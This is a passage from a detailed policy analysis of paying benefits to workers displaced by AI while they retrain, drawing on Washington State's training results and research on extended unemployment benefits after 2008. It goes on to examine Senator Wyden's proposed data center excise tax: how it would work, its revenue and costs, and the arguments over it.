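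The second option fits the evidence better. The first could still be reasonable for workers displaced by AI, because someone whose occupation has collapsed may be glad to earn their old wage again. Even then, the state would need to show that participants did better than they would have by taking another job immediately.

### Which courses worked better

None of the 20 most popular types of training raised participants' earnings on average. Losses were smaller for people who studied health care, education or protective services, such as firefighting and law enforcement. Younger people who took health care courses gained on average, and courses in education, mechanics, transportation and physics were also among the better choices for them. Younger people who studied information services lost earnings.

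Comparisons between fields are less reliable than the overall result because people choose their own courses. Those who choose nursing may differ from those who choose computing in ways that affect their earnings regardless of what they learn.

JLARC suggested limiting the programme to higher-wage occupations, such as information technology. It cited a New Orleans programme that raised earnings by requiring training in advanced manufacturing, health care or information technology. Washington's results give little support for including computing. The restriction would also have broken the conditions of the 2009 federal offer, which did not let states limit the benefit to courses for high-wage jobs. If Congress wants to let states steer people towards better-paid work, it should not repeat that rule.

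### Is a year of benefits long enough?

Workers use up some of their benefits before a course begins, so the table assumes that a worker starts training 12 weeks after losing a job and draws benefits throughout. It counts a two-year degree as 91 weeks, from September of one year to June two calendar years later. The last two columns show how many weeks of the course would be left when benefits ran out.

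| Course | Length | Unpaid with 52 weeks of benefits | Unpaid with 38 weeks of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month certificate | 26 weeks | 0 | 0 |
| Nine-month certificate | 39 weeks | 0 | 13 |
| Two-year degree | 91 weeks | 51 | 65 |

The 38-week column is for a state that pays 12 weeks of regular benefits. Workers may have less time for training than the table suggests, because many courses start only at fixed times of year. Someone with 52 weeks of benefits who lost a job in January and whose course began in September would use about 35 weeks before the first class, leaving about 17 for the course.

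Apprentices differ because they are employees and earn a wage from the start. Extra weeks of benefits could support someone on a preparatory course, but once the apprenticeship began, the worker's problem would be low pay.

Washington's participants typically spent two to three years in training and out of work, far longer than their benefits could last. The application includes a question about how they will pay for training and living expenses once the benefits end. People with savings or a working partner can cover these costs more easily than the low-paid workers who gain most from the programme.

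People approved between 2016 and 2019 drew an average of 15 to 17 weeks of the extra benefits, well short of 26. Some never started training, and others left early because they had found a job. A longer maximum would therefore help a minority of participants, and would cost less than if everyone drew all the extra weeks.

Glass reports on a survey of people approved from 2015 to 2019, in which 1,730 respondents had completed their training and 548 had stopped early. Of those who stopped early, 178 said their benefits had run out first. That is about a third of those who stopped, but only 8% of the two groups combined. The real effect may be larger, because only 54% of those surveyed gave usable answers, and some workers presumably chose a shorter course or never applied because they could not afford to live without benefits.

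In the survey, 58% said they had used their weekly benefits to help pay for tuition, and 117 of those who stopped training gave a lack of money for tuition, fees or books as a reason.

### Choosing a course while AI changes the jobs

Between 2015 and 2020, Washington's participants earned more certificates and degrees in technical accounting and bookkeeping than in any other subject. Other popular subjects included computer programming, office and clerical work, and marketing. These choices were sensible at the time, because the state approved training only for occupations it considered in high demand, but AI can now do many of the tasks in these fields.

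Participants also studied welding, diesel mechanics, nursing assistance, and heating and air conditioning repair. Much of that work is physical, which probably makes it safer from today's AI, but demand may not last for the rest of a 35-year-old's career. Wages could also fall if many displaced office workers trained for the same few trades.

Washington State updates its list of occupations at least once a year, but participants choose a course at the start and may take two or three years to finish, by which time demand for the occupation may have fallen. A state could reduce this risk by checking the new occupation for exposure to AI as well as for current vacancies. Otherwise, it might pay transition wages to a bookkeeper who lost their job to AI while they train for payroll administration, which AI could also take over.

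A shorter course gives AI less time to change the job market before the worker finishes, and it reduces the lock-in effect. However, Hyman found lasting gains only in states where people trained for longer. One compromise is a longer programme that awards certificates along the way. Washington's nursing students, for example, can qualify as nursing assistants before they finish, so they have a qualification to show employers if their money runs out.

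Under Washington's rules, the worker carries nearly all the risk of choosing badly. State and college staff help with forms and point people to lists of occupations, but they don't advise them on which career to choose or warn them that they may lose earnings. The auditors suggested requiring that warning, which would cost very little. A 50-year-old analyst considering a two-year course should know that most people of that age who retrained in Washington ended up with less money.

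Some people will choose their new occupation well and still lose that job to AI. Washington State makes most participants wait five years before they can receive training benefits again, but it exempts dislocated workers. A federal programme with a similar wait would need a similar exemption, or people who had already retrained once could be denied benefits the second time.

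## What longer benefits did to job search after 2008

Washington's trainees lost earnings mainly because their courses kept them out of work. Extra weeks of benefits can also delay a return to work for people who aren't training, because claimants with more weeks left have less reason to hurry. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress extended benefits to as many as 99 weeks in the worst-hit states without requiring training. Economists still disagree about how that affected unemployment.

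### How benefits reached 99 weeks

In June 2008 President George W. Bush signed a law creating Emergency Unemployment Compensation, a temporary federal programme for people who had used up their state benefits. It paid the same weekly amount as the state. Congress amended the programme 11 times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Unemployment Compensation (EUC08)* (2014). These were the main changes:

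| Starting | Emergency weeks | State unemployment needed for the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | 13 | None |
| November 2008 | Up to 33 | 6% |
| November 2009 | Up to 53 | 8.5% |
| September 2012 | Up to 47 | 9% |
| End of December 2013 | 0 | Programme ended |

At the peak, a worker could draw three kinds of benefit in turn:

26 regular weeks + 53 emergency weeks + 20 extended weeks = 99 weeks

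From February 2009 the federal government paid for nearly all the added weeks. But Congress often renewed the programme for only a month or two at a time and let it lapse five times. The longest lapse lasted 49 days in the summer of 2010, and Congress later restored the missed payments. Workers could not safely have planned a one-year course around this money. When the programme ended, payments stopped at once, even for people who had weeks left.

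Meanwhile, eight states shortened their regular benefits. Federal law barred them from cutting the weekly amount while the emergency programme lasted, but they could cut the number of weeks. The number of emergency weeks was a proportion of a state's regular weeks, so a state that cut its regular weeks also reduced the federal weeks its workers could receive.

### The objection, the reply and the trade-off

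Critics of longer benefits usually argue that people search less hard or turn down jobs they would otherwise take. Supporters reply that people still have to eat and pay rent, and that someone with more time may find a job that suits their skills better. *The Effects of Extended Unemployment Insurance over the Business Cycle* (Schmieder, von Wachter and Bender, 2012) cites research that found people who use up their benefits cut their spending significantly.

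A longer benefit is worth having while its value in protecting spending exceeds the cost of the extra unemployment it causes. In the model that Schmieder and his co-authors use, some of the extra money goes to people who would have run out of benefits and still been out of work. The rest goes to people who are out of work only because they searched less, and the government also loses the taxes they would have paid. In simplified form, an extension is worthwhile if:

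A × (V − 1) > B + T

A is the money for people who would have run out of benefits anyway, and V is how much good a dollar does them compared with how much it does a taxpayer. B is the money spent because people search more slowly, and T is the lost tax revenue.

Suppose an extension costs $100 per claimant, of which $55 is A and $45 is B. Ignoring lost taxes, V has to be at least 1.82, because $55 × 0.82 is about $45. A dollar could easily do that much more good for someone who can't pay the rent, but is less likely to for someone with large savings or a well-paid partner.

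### Missouri's sudden cut

In early 2011, four Missouri state senators were blocking a bill to accept federal money for extended benefits. A compromise ended the dispute by cutting regular benefits from 26 weeks to 20, which also removed ten weeks of emergency benefits. People who claimed after 13 April could get 57 weeks in total instead of 73. The cut became law five days after it became public, so claimants had almost no chance to avoid it by applying early.

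*Potential Unemployment Insurance Duration and Labor Supply* (Johnston and Mas, 2020) compared people who claimed just before Missouri's cut with people who claimed just after it, so both groups were looking for work in the same labor market at the same time. The group with 16 fewer weeks available drew benefits for 7.2 fewer weeks on average and spent about four fewer weeks out of work. That is 0.45 fewer weeks of benefits and 0.25 fewer weeks out of work for each week cut.

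Many people responded to the cut long before their benefits ran out. By week 20, the group with shorter benefits was 7.5 percentage points less likely to be receiving benefits. In the first full quarter after the cut, that group's employment rate was 8.5 percentage points higher.

These early exits explain about 45% of the fall in weeks paid, which is the split in the $100 example. The rest came from people who ran out of benefits sooner. Running out did not seem to push them into work, because the lead in employment held by the group whose benefits were cut didn't grow while the other group could still draw benefits. This late comparison is less reliable, though, because the people who responded most to the cut had already left the first group. At Missouri's average benefit of $260 a week, someone who stayed out of work throughout lost $4,160.

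The cut had no significant effect on what people earned when they returned to work, which doesn't support the idea that more time leads to a better job. Of three other studies Johnston and Mas cite, one found that longer benefits raised wages, one found that they lowered wages, and one found no significant effect.

The Missouri estimates could overstate the effect of a national extension. Some claimants may have thought they would get only 20 weeks, not knowing that federal benefits would follow. Johnston and Mas found nothing in the press or in the state's letters that would have caused this mistake, but slightly more people left just before week 20, as they would have if they had made it. People may also respond more strongly to a cut than to an extension.

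### Germany's age limits

In Germany between 1987 and 1999, the length of unemployment benefits depended on a claimant's exact age. People with a long work record could draw benefits for 12 months at age 41, 18 months from age 42, 22 months from age 44 and 26 months from age 49. People just below and just above each cutoff are otherwise very similar, so Schmieder and his co-authors could attribute a sudden difference in their time out of work to the longer benefits.

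At age 42, people eligible for six extra months of benefits stayed out of work 0.78 months longer, or 0.13 months for each extra month of benefits. The four-month increases at ages 44 and 49 lengthened time out of work by 0.10 and 0.11 months per extra month. Each extra month of available benefits therefore kept people out of work about three days longer.

The effect in Germany was less than half the effect in Missouri. One likely reason is that Germans with few assets could move to a lower, means-tested payment with no time limit, so the end of regular benefits mattered less to them. The effect was somewhat larger among people unlikely to get that payment.

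The age limits stayed the same in good years and bad, so the researchers could repeat the comparison for each year. Longer benefits delayed the return to work by about as much in recessions as in other years, or slightly less. But more people used up their benefits in recessions, so more of the extra money went to people whose benefits would otherwise have run out. This supports paying for more weeks when jobs are scarce.

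*The Long-Term Effects of Unemployment Insurance Extensions on Employment* (Schmieder, von Wachter and Bender, 2012) also counted later periods out of work. This reduced the estimated effect of longer benefits on time out of work by about 25%, mainly because people who received them were less likely to be out of work again after their first spell ended.

### The dispute over whole labor markets

Comparing individual claimants can't show whether longer benefits change how many jobs employers offer. Hagedorn, Karahan and colleagues (2013), in *Unemployment Benefits and Unemployment in the Great Recession*, argue that employers create fewer jobs when benefits last longer, because workers can hold out for higher pay, which makes hiring less profitable.

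To test the effect of longer benefits, one study compared neighboring counties on opposite sides of state borders, which share a local economy but whose benefits depend on conditions in the whole state. Unemployment was higher on the side with longer benefits. The study estimates that without the extensions, the national unemployment rate in 2011 would have been 2 percentage points lower than its actual level of about 9%.

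Another group of economists, led by Christopher Boone, also compared counties and found that longer benefits had a very small positive effect on employment that they could not distinguish from zero, according to Equitable Growth. Equitable Growth's *Do extended U.S. unemployment insurance benefits reduce employment?* explains that Boone's group used a different statistical method and counted jobs from employers' unemployment insurance records, whereas the earlier study used county unemployment figures that officials partly estimate with a model. Hagedorn and his co-authors say their results also hold in payroll records, so the data may not be the main reason for the disagreement.

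Chodorow-Reich, Coglianese and Karabarbounis (2019) found in *The Macro Effects of Unemployment Benefit Extensions* that the extensions after 2008 raised unemployment by at most 0.3 percentage points. They used errors in official statistics, which worked like an experiment if they were random. A state's extra weeks of benefits depended on its unemployment rate as first published, which statisticians later revised, so some states had more or fewer weeks than the corrected figures would have given them.

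Hagedorn, Manovskii and Mitman (2016), in *Interpreting Recent Quasi-Experimental Evidence on the Effects of Unemployment Benefit Extensions*, had criticized an earlier version of that study because the errors in benefits were not random. Suppose extra weeks start at 6.5% unemployment. A state's true rate rises from 6.3% to 6.6%, but the first estimate is 6.4%, so the state has too few weeks of benefits because its unemployment rose. Such cases link shorter benefits to higher unemployment, which could hide some of the harm from longer ones. The three economists also argue that employers respond to the benefits they expect in future, so a brief error would show only part of the effect.

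Missouri cut benefits for political reasons, so its cut avoids the problem with the triggers. The state's unemployment rate was 8.6% at the time, and Johnston and Mas found that it then fell by 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points relative to other states. This drop was at least as large as the responses of individual claimants would predict, so the people who searched harder don't seem to have taken jobs from others. But Mitman, Karahan and Moore, in *Micro and Macro Effects of UI Policies*, attribute at least half of the cut's total effect to employers offering more jobs. Economists therefore disagree about how much of the response came from workers.

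The Missouri evidence suggests that the effect is not negligible, but it comes from one state during a recovery. *Disemployment Effects of Unemployment Insurance* (Cohen and Ganong, 2025), a wider review, could not rule out that the effects on individuals and on whole markets are the same size. The individual estimates are therefore a reasonable starting point for 26 more weeks, though the true effect on the whole market could be larger or smaller.

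### What 26 more weeks might do

The extra time out of work is the number of added weeks multiplied by the effect of each one:

extra weeks out of work = 26 × effect per added week

The table includes an older American estimate by Lawrence Katz and Bruce Meyer, which Hagedorn and colleagues describe as the accepted benchmark.

| Evidence | Effect per added week | Effect of 26 added weeks |
|---|---|---|
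| Germany | 0.10 to 0.13 | 2.6 to 3.4 weeks |
| Katz and Meyer | 0.16 to 0.20 | 4.2 to 5.2 weeks |
| Missouri | 0.25 | 6.5 weeks |

A fair range is therefore about three to six and a half extra weeks out of work per claimant, averaged over everyone who could draw the added weeks, including those who find a job in the first month. Katz and Meyer's estimate fits the October bill best in one respect, because it covers extensions that begin after six months. The extra weeks in Missouri and Germany came much later, when fewer people were still out of work.

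The true effect could be lower than these studies suggest. Cohen and Ganong found that statistically significant results were eight times more likely to be published than others. Correcting for this reduced the average effect by a third across the research they reviewed, which the Becker Friedman Institute puts at 57 studies. The same correction would reduce Katz and Meyer's figure to about three weeks.

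Cohen and Ganong also estimate that the best replacement rate for the United States is 28%, far below the 75% in the October bill's formula. This estimate concerns the size of the weekly payment, not the number of weeks, so someone who accepts it would object more to Title I than to transition wages.

The pandemic is a poor guide to the effect of longer benefits. In 2020, Congress raised payments by $600 a week at the same time as it extended them, and many employers had closed for reasons unrelated to how hard people looked for work.

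### If payment depends on training

The added weeks after 2008 went to people who were supposed to be looking for work, whereas the state would excuse recipients of transition wages from looking. The training condition would deter some claimants, but those who enrolled would stay out of work much longer than the table suggests, because people search less for jobs while they are in training (the lock-in effect).

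The total amount of work lost depends on how many people enroll. If 1,000 claimants could draw 26 more weeks with no conditions, they would lose between 2,600 and 6,500 weeks of work. In Washington State, fewer than 10 in every 1,000 claimants got training benefits, and each lost about a year's pay. Together, their losses equal at most 520 weeks of work. If 100 in every 1,000 enrolled and each lost as much, the total would be 5,200 weeks, which is within the range for an extension with no conditions.

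Extra weeks out of work are a side effect of an ordinary benefit extension, but transition wages are meant to give workers time in class, which could be worthwhile if the course leads to better work.

Missouri's claimants changed their behavior in the first few months, well before their benefits ended. Someone who expected to receive transition wages might also search less during the 26 regular weeks, which is another reason to reserve long courses for people whose search is going badly. The Missouri results also give some support to waiting before offering these courses, because extra weeks of benefits did not seem to delay a return to work for people already out of work for more than a year.

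### When the jobs are not coming back

In a recession, longer benefits can support people until employers start hiring again. But a translator whose occupation is disappearing may find fewer openings after a year of searching than at the start. Extra weeks of benefits would still help the translator pay the rent, but they would improve the translator's prospects only if the translator used the time to move into other work.

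Benefits based on an old wage can also discourage people from taking a new job when their skills have lost value. In New Jersey, the worker who used to earn $1,500 a week receives $900 in benefits. If the best available job now pays $700, taking it would reduce their income by $200 a week. In theory, longer benefits should have a stronger effect on people facing large pay cuts. But in Germany, Schmieder and colleagues found that the effect was not significantly different in industries where many jobs were disappearing or where displaced workers took the largest pay cuts. That is reassuring, although whole industries are a rough substitute for occupations, and a German steelworker could often move to another factory.

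An Austrian program offers a closer comparison to permanent job loss because it gave much longer benefits to older workers in regions where the steel industry was shrinking. According to Johnston and Mas, individuals responded about as strongly as in Missouri, by around 0.3 weeks for each week added, but the effect on the whole labor market was smaller. This is probably because when some people searched less, others took the jobs. If 20 translators are competing for five openings and ten of them leave to retrain, employers can still fill all five. But the program was partly a route into early retirement, so its participants had less reason to return to work than a 35-year-old would.

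The effect on employers could be larger if a benefit is permanent. Hagedorn and colleagues estimate that 20 extra weeks for one year would raise a state's unemployment rate by 0.5 points, while ten extra weeks permanently would raise it by 0.8. Transition wages would be permanent but would cover too few workers to affect pay much across a state. The argument applies more to the bill's minimum of 26 regular weeks, which would permanently add 14 weeks for many claimants in Florida. If the effect scales in proportion to the weeks added, Hagedorn's estimate implies a rise of about 1.1 points in the state's unemployment rate. Chodorow-Reich's estimate, which comes from temporary extensions, implies a rise of less than 0.1.

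## The proposed data center tax and the cost of the benefit

State payroll taxes would pay for the longer regular benefits in Title I, but Wyden wants to fund help for workers displaced by AI by taxing data centers, which house the computers that run AI and other online services. He released a separate draft tax package on the same day as the October bill. The Senate Finance Committee announced it as an excise tax (a tax on one kind of product or activity) "to Fund Worker Assistance". The package would also end several tax breaks for data centers.

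The tax's design comes from *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), a white paper by the Senate Finance Committee's Democratic staff. Wyden published it on 6 August and opened it to comments until the end of that month. The October draft may differ from it in places.

### How the excise tax would work

The tax would be a percentage of a data center's gross receipts, or its total revenue from selling services, before costs. The white paper proposes "a low single-digit rate", and the October announcement gives no figure. The company that runs the center and can sell its services would pay the tax, even if another company owns the building.

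The staff would exempt:

- internet infrastructure
- small corporate IT departments that serve a company's own workforce, unless the company sells AI, cloud computing or similar services
- small local operators, unless they sell to a hyperscaler, one of the giant companies that build data centers on the largest scale

Older equipment would also get relief, because the staff date the building boom from the end of 2023. For all but the largest companies, the tax would fall in proportion to the share of assets that predate 2024:

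tax = rate × receipts × (1 − pre-2024 assets ÷ all assets)

In the staff's example, a data center has $1 million of assets from 2023 and $4 million from 2025, so its tax falls by 20%. At a 2% rate, such a center with $2 million in receipts would owe $32,000 instead of $40,000.

A tax on receipts has an obvious gap. A company that trains its own AI in its own data center sells nothing to anyone, so it has no receipts to tax. The staff would close this gap by working out a minimum figure from the center's costs and taxing that figure or the actual receipts, whichever is greater:

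minimum receipts = (part of the asset cost + yearly expenses) × (1 + profit markup)

The white paper doesn't give the markup or the share of building and equipment costs that would count each year. Suppose a data center's buildings and equipment cost $10 billion, a fifth of that counts each year, and rent, wages and electricity add $500 million. With a 20% markup on the $2.5 billion total, the minimum taxable amount would be $3 billion, and the operator would owe $60 million at a 2% rate. That would pay about 2,500 workers $933 a week for 26 weeks.

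This minimum would apply to operators with data center assets above a set amount, for example $25 billion. It would also cover any center that sells more than half its services to a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on them. The staff included the customer rule because a hyperscaler can control a center without owning it by promising, before the center is built, to rent all of it for years.

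### The tax breaks that data centers would lose

The largest of these tax breaks is probably bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment from its taxable profit in the first year of use. Normally the company must spread the deduction over several years.

Take a company that buys $100 million of servers and pays the 21% corporate tax rate. With bonus depreciation, it saves $21 million in tax in the first year. If it had to spread the cost evenly over five years, it would save $4.2 million a year, which also adds up to $21 million. The government would collect $16.8 million more in the first year and $16.8 million less over the next four.

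Ending the break therefore brings tax payments forward more than it increases them. In *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson of the Tax Foundation estimate that a similar bill from Senator Mark Warner would raise $29.9 billion from 2027 to 2036, or $18.2 billion after allowing for a slightly smaller economy. Before that allowance, the yearly revenue falls from $6.9 billion in 2027 to $0.6 billion in 2033, then turns negative. The Tax Foundation is a research group that generally opposes taxes aimed at particular industries.

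At $933 a week for 26 weeks, the 2027 revenue would pay for benefits for about 284,000 people, and the 2033 revenue for about 25,000. Warner's bill exempts data centers with high environmental ratings and those that do little AI work, so Wyden's version could raise more, but its revenue would probably decline similarly.

Data centers would also lose research and development tax credits and the benefits of Opportunity Zones, which reduce investors' taxes on projects in selected low-income areas. According to the white paper, data centers shouldn't get the zone benefits because they create few lasting jobs in those areas. The paper also proposes ending favorable treatment of rent that new data centers pay to real estate investment trusts, companies that own property and pay little corporate tax. The October announcement doesn't mention the trusts, and the August paper doesn't mention the research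 credits.

The staff call all these incentives unnecessary because they expect hyperscalers to spend roughly $700 billion on data centers this year. The property industry's newsletter, Roundtable Weekly, calls the changes "discriminatory tax penalties" because they would exclude data centers from rules that apply to other kinds of investment. That is a fair description for bonus depreciation, which a bakery can use when it buys ovens, but it doesn't show that data centers need the break. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports that even Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute, who warns against blocking data centers, expects companies to build them without subsidies and would end those subsidies first.

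### Is the money reserved for transition wages?

The tax and transition wages seem to be linked politically rather than legally. They are in separate drafts, so Congress could pass either without the other. The committee lists Schumer, Bennet and Warren as co-sponsors of the benefits bill but names only Wyden on the tax package. In its announcement, the committee promises money for "worker assistance", which could mean many things, and doesn't mention a trust fund.

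In August, Democratic staff on the Senate Finance Committee were still asking the public how Congress should use the tax revenue. They said Wyden thought helping people hurt by AI should be "a priority". They also wanted the tax to support communities dealing with higher energy prices and strained water supplies, so workers might have to share the money.

Other bills would guarantee in law where their tax revenue goes. Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon has proposed a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity used by larger data centers. Her bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act* (2026), would amend the tax code to send a fifth of the revenue to a named trust fund. Representative Greg Casar of Texas would put the revenue from his proposed AI tax in a trust fund for job programmes.

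Without a trust fund, the tax revenue would go into the general budget, and a government could cut transition wages while keeping the tax. A trust fund wouldn't fully prevent this, because a later Congress could change the law.

The October bill doesn't rely on a single source of money:

| Part of the bill | Who would pay |
|---|---|
| Higher and longer regular benefits | Employers, through state payroll taxes |
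| Extended benefits | The federal government in full, if the bill follows the 2025 text |
| Transition wages | Not specified in the announcement, which links worker assistance to the data center tax |
| Transition scholarships | Not specified in the announcement |
| Jobseeker allowance | Not specified in the announcement |
| Earned income credit change | The general federal budget |

### Payroll taxes or general revenue instead

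Congress could pay for transition wages by raising the federal unemployment tax, which normally costs employers $42 per worker and brought in $7.2 billion in fiscal 2025. Employers would have to pay about $14 more per worker to raise another $2.4 billion, or about $71 more to raise another $12.1 billion.

These amounts are small, and the states and the federal government already know how to collect them. But because the tax covers only the first $7,000 of each worker's earnings, an employer pays as much for a full-time cashier as for a software developer. A restaurant with 30 employees and no AI would pay more than a software company with ten. The tax is also an odd way to pay for the effects of replacing workers with software, because it makes workers slightly more expensive to employ.

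One advantage of state payroll taxes over a data center tax is that experience rating makes the firms that lay people off pay part of the cost. But charging firms for transition wages this way would discourage them from admitting that AI caused the layoffs.

Paying for the benefit from general revenue would spread the cost over all taxpayers, as Trade Adjustment Assistance did. The drawback is the government's debt. Gordon and Patel's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* cites a Congressional Budget Office projection that the debt will rise from 101% of gross domestic product (GDP) to 175% by 2056. Gordon and Patel would rather tax income from capital, such as profits and investment gains, more heavily across the whole economy than single out AI.

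AI's effect on general revenue is disputed. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, warns that AI could shrink the tax base, because about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labor. But Gordon and Patel describe research by the economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner in which AI improves the budget in every scenario, and debt falls most when AI replaces workers and the gains go to the wealthy.

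The two views are compatible if AI makes the economy grow enough, because total tax revenue can then rise even though each dollar that moves from wages to profits yields less tax. In Dynan's scenarios, the government could afford to help displaced workers without a special tax, although debt would keep rising as a share of GDP even with the gains from AI.

### What transition wages would cost

The committee's announcement gives no estimate of what transition wages would cost or what the excise tax would raise. The Congressional Budget Office normally estimates a bill's cost after a committee approves it, and no committee has approved this one.

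The cost of the weekly payments alone is simple to work out:

cost = participants × weekly benefit × weeks drawn

The worker in the earlier example, who used to earn $1,500 a week, would receive $933 a week under the bill's minimum standards, or $24,258 over 26 weeks. The next table compares that total with the cost at today's average benefit of $492 a week, and with the cost of 16 weeks of payments, about the average that participants in Washington State drew.

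| Weekly payment and duration | 100,000 participants | 500,000 participants |
|---|---|---|
| $933 for 26 weeks | $2.4 billion | $12.1 billion |
| $933 for 16 weeks | $1.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| $492 for 26 weeks | $1.3 billion | $6.4 billion |
| $492 for 16 weeks | $0.8 billion | $3.9 billion |

The figures range from about 2% to more than 25% of the country's expected spending on regular unemployment benefits in fiscal 2026.

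The number of participants matters most and is the hardest to predict. It depends on how many people qualify and how many of them enroll. Employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, while close to 2 million people a year use up their regular benefits. Estimates for Trade Adjustment Assistance put the share of eligible workers who used it at 25% to 45%. At $933 for 26 weeks, the yearly cost would be roughly:

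| Share who take part | Workers in AI-attributed cuts | Everyone who uses up benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 25% | $0.9 billion | $12.1 billion |
| 45% | $1.6 billion | $21.8 billion |

Dropping the requirement to prove that AI caused the job loss would therefore multiply the cost by about 14 if the same share took part. That share would probably be lower, because many people who use up their benefits could return to their old occupation and wouldn't want a long course. Washington State approves fewer than one claimant in 100. The same rate nationally would mean fewer than 54,000 participants a year and a cost of at most $1.3 billion.

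The programme would reach 500,000 people only if AI caused far more job losses than employers have reported, or if the benefit were also open to people who lost work for other reasons. Larger job losses from AI could raise the cost very quickly. If employers cut a million jobs because of AI in one year and 45% of those workers retrained, transition wages would cost $10.9 billion.

Trade Adjustment Assistance spent an average of about $13,000 on training benefits per worker in training. At that rate, tuition would add $1.3 billion for 100,000 people, bringing the total cost to $3.7 billion, or $6.5 billion for 500,000 people, bringing it to $18.6 billion. The bill's scholarship pilot would presumably cover only some of the tuition, leaving workers or existing student aid to pay the rest.

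Administration would add to the cost, especially if officials had to investigate why each person lost a job. Federal income tax on the benefits would recover a little of the money, but the government would lose the tax that people would have paid if they had gone back to work sooner.

### Could the tax cover it?

Without a rate or an official estimate of data centers' receipts, nobody can say from the published proposal how much the excise tax would raise. It is possible to work backwards from the cost:

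receipts needed = cost of the benefit ÷ tax rate

| Tax rate | Receipts needed for $2.4 billion | Receipts needed for $12.1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $243 billion | $1,213 billion |
| 2% | $121 billion | $606 billion |
| 3% | $81 billion | $404 billion |

These figures are taxable receipts, after the exemptions. Hyperscalers are spending $700 billion this year, but that is mostly the cost of building, and a center earns its money over many years, so the spending can't be used as an estimate of receipts. It does suggest that a 2% tax could pay for a small program once the new centers were operating. Paying for 500,000 people would be much harder, particularly if communities also received a share of the tax.

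Salinas expects her electricity tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy. That would cover transition wages for about 73,000 people, though Salinas intends the money for other purposes, such as affordable housing and public lands.

New taxes can also take time to raise money. This year Virginia adopted a tax on data centers' electricity use, which TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026) describes as the first in the country. As of October, the revenue was arriving slowly, according to Scott's *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly* (2026). A federal program that could pay only from tax already collected might have to turn away its first applicants.

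### Should data centers pay for lost jobs?

Wyden's staff argue it is "only logical" to ask the companies that build data centers and benefit from them to contribute. If AI makes the country richer by replacing some people's work, those who gain can compensate those who lose and still be better off. A translator who loses a career to AI has no say in the change and may get none of the gains.

Ramzanali adds that the industry pays little tax now. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI don't make a profit, so they owe no federal corporate income tax. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are profitable, but they received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. A tax on receipts would apply even to a company that operates data centers at a loss.

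Lautz and colleagues think the ordinary tax system will capture unusually large profits from AI without a special tax. That is hard to accept in the short run, because Ramzanali puts Amazon's effective federal tax rate at 1.4% and Alphabet's at 7.9%, compared with an official rate of 21%. Part of the gap should close when these companies have used up their early deductions. But a company that buys more equipment every year keeps getting new deductions, so the larger tax payments may not come for a long time.

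It is harder to say whether data centers are the right thing to tax. They also store medical records, stream films and process card payments, and the tax proposed in the white paper would apply whether or not they run AI. The amount of computing is also a poor measure of lost jobs. A company might use a lot of computing to design a drug without replacing anyone, while software that needs little computing could do the work of a whole accounts department.

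Public support for the principle may not extend to this tax either. Ramzanali cites a June 2026 poll, published by the progressive campaign group Working Families Power, in which 69% of working-class voters supported taxing "large corporations that replace workers with AI" to fund help for workers. Most of those corporations don't operate data centers.

Congress could instead tax employers, for example through a surcharge for each displaced worker, which is one of Ramzanali's 34 options. But officials would have to decide which jobs AI had eliminated, and every employer would have a reason to dispute their decisions. Supporters of the data center tax can best reply that it would raise money for displaced workers without measuring displacement, just as a cigarette tax can help pay for hospitals without identifying which smokers will get cancer.

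### Higher prices and moves abroad

Operators may pass the tax on to their customers. If they passed on all of a 2% tax, a company that spent $1 million a year on computing would pay about $20,000 more. Hospitals and universities that rent computing would pay as well, while those with small data centers of their own would be exempt.

Higher computing prices would still be partly consistent with the principle that those who gain from AI should contribute. Lautz and colleagues point to research showing that the benefits of new technology mostly go to people other than its inventors. If so, the businesses that save money by using AI are among those who gain, and they would contribute through the higher prices. Customers who use computing for other things would pay more too, which is harder to justify.

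How much operators could absorb depends on their profit margins, because a tax on receipts ignores costs:

tax as a share of profit = tax rate ÷ profit margin

Lautz and colleagues show that a 4% tax on receipts can take 40% of a company's profit if its profit margin is 10%, and 200% if its margin is 2%. A company with a 40% margin would lose only 10% of its profit. The tax would therefore be hardest on smaller, less profitable operators that were still too big for the exemption, although Wyden's staff want the largest companies to bear most of it.

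Companies could also build their next data centers in other countries. The excise tax covers centers in the United States, and the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff left open how to treat foreign centers that serve American customers. They say any rule against avoidance should consider the U.S. lead in advanced data centers and how far non-tax obstacles would stop companies from using foreign centers to avoid the tax.

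The white paper is firmer about data centers in space. If the owner of one claimed that it was outside the country, its American customers would have to withhold tax from their payments. Congress could apply the same rule to data centers in Canada or the Gulf, but the rule might conflict with trade agreements, and the government would have to trace which computers had done the work.

In November, President Trump threatened a large tax on American technology companies that build AI data centers overseas (Hill, 2026, *Trump Threatens Tax on U.S. Tech Companies Building AI Data Centers Abroad*). If Congress passed both this tax and the proposed data center tax, American companies would have less to gain by building overseas, but Trump's tax wouldn't apply to foreign competitors.

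A low rate makes companies less likely to move data centers abroad. State decisions may matter more, because new projects could cost upwards of 7% more in states that repeal their sales tax exemptions (Collins, 2026, *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions*). A company can avoid a state's tax by building in another state, but it would have to leave the country to avoid Wyden's.

Gordon and Patel identify a trade-off in any tax on AI. A high rate slows the technology but leaves less to tax, while a rate low enough to raise dependable money does little to slow it. Wyden has chosen the lower rate. According to Becker (2026), in *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers*, his plan is milder than the nationwide moratorium on new data centers that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed. Wyden's tax would pay for some of the retraining but would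 hardly reduce the number of people who need it.

### When layoffs rise and revenue doesn't

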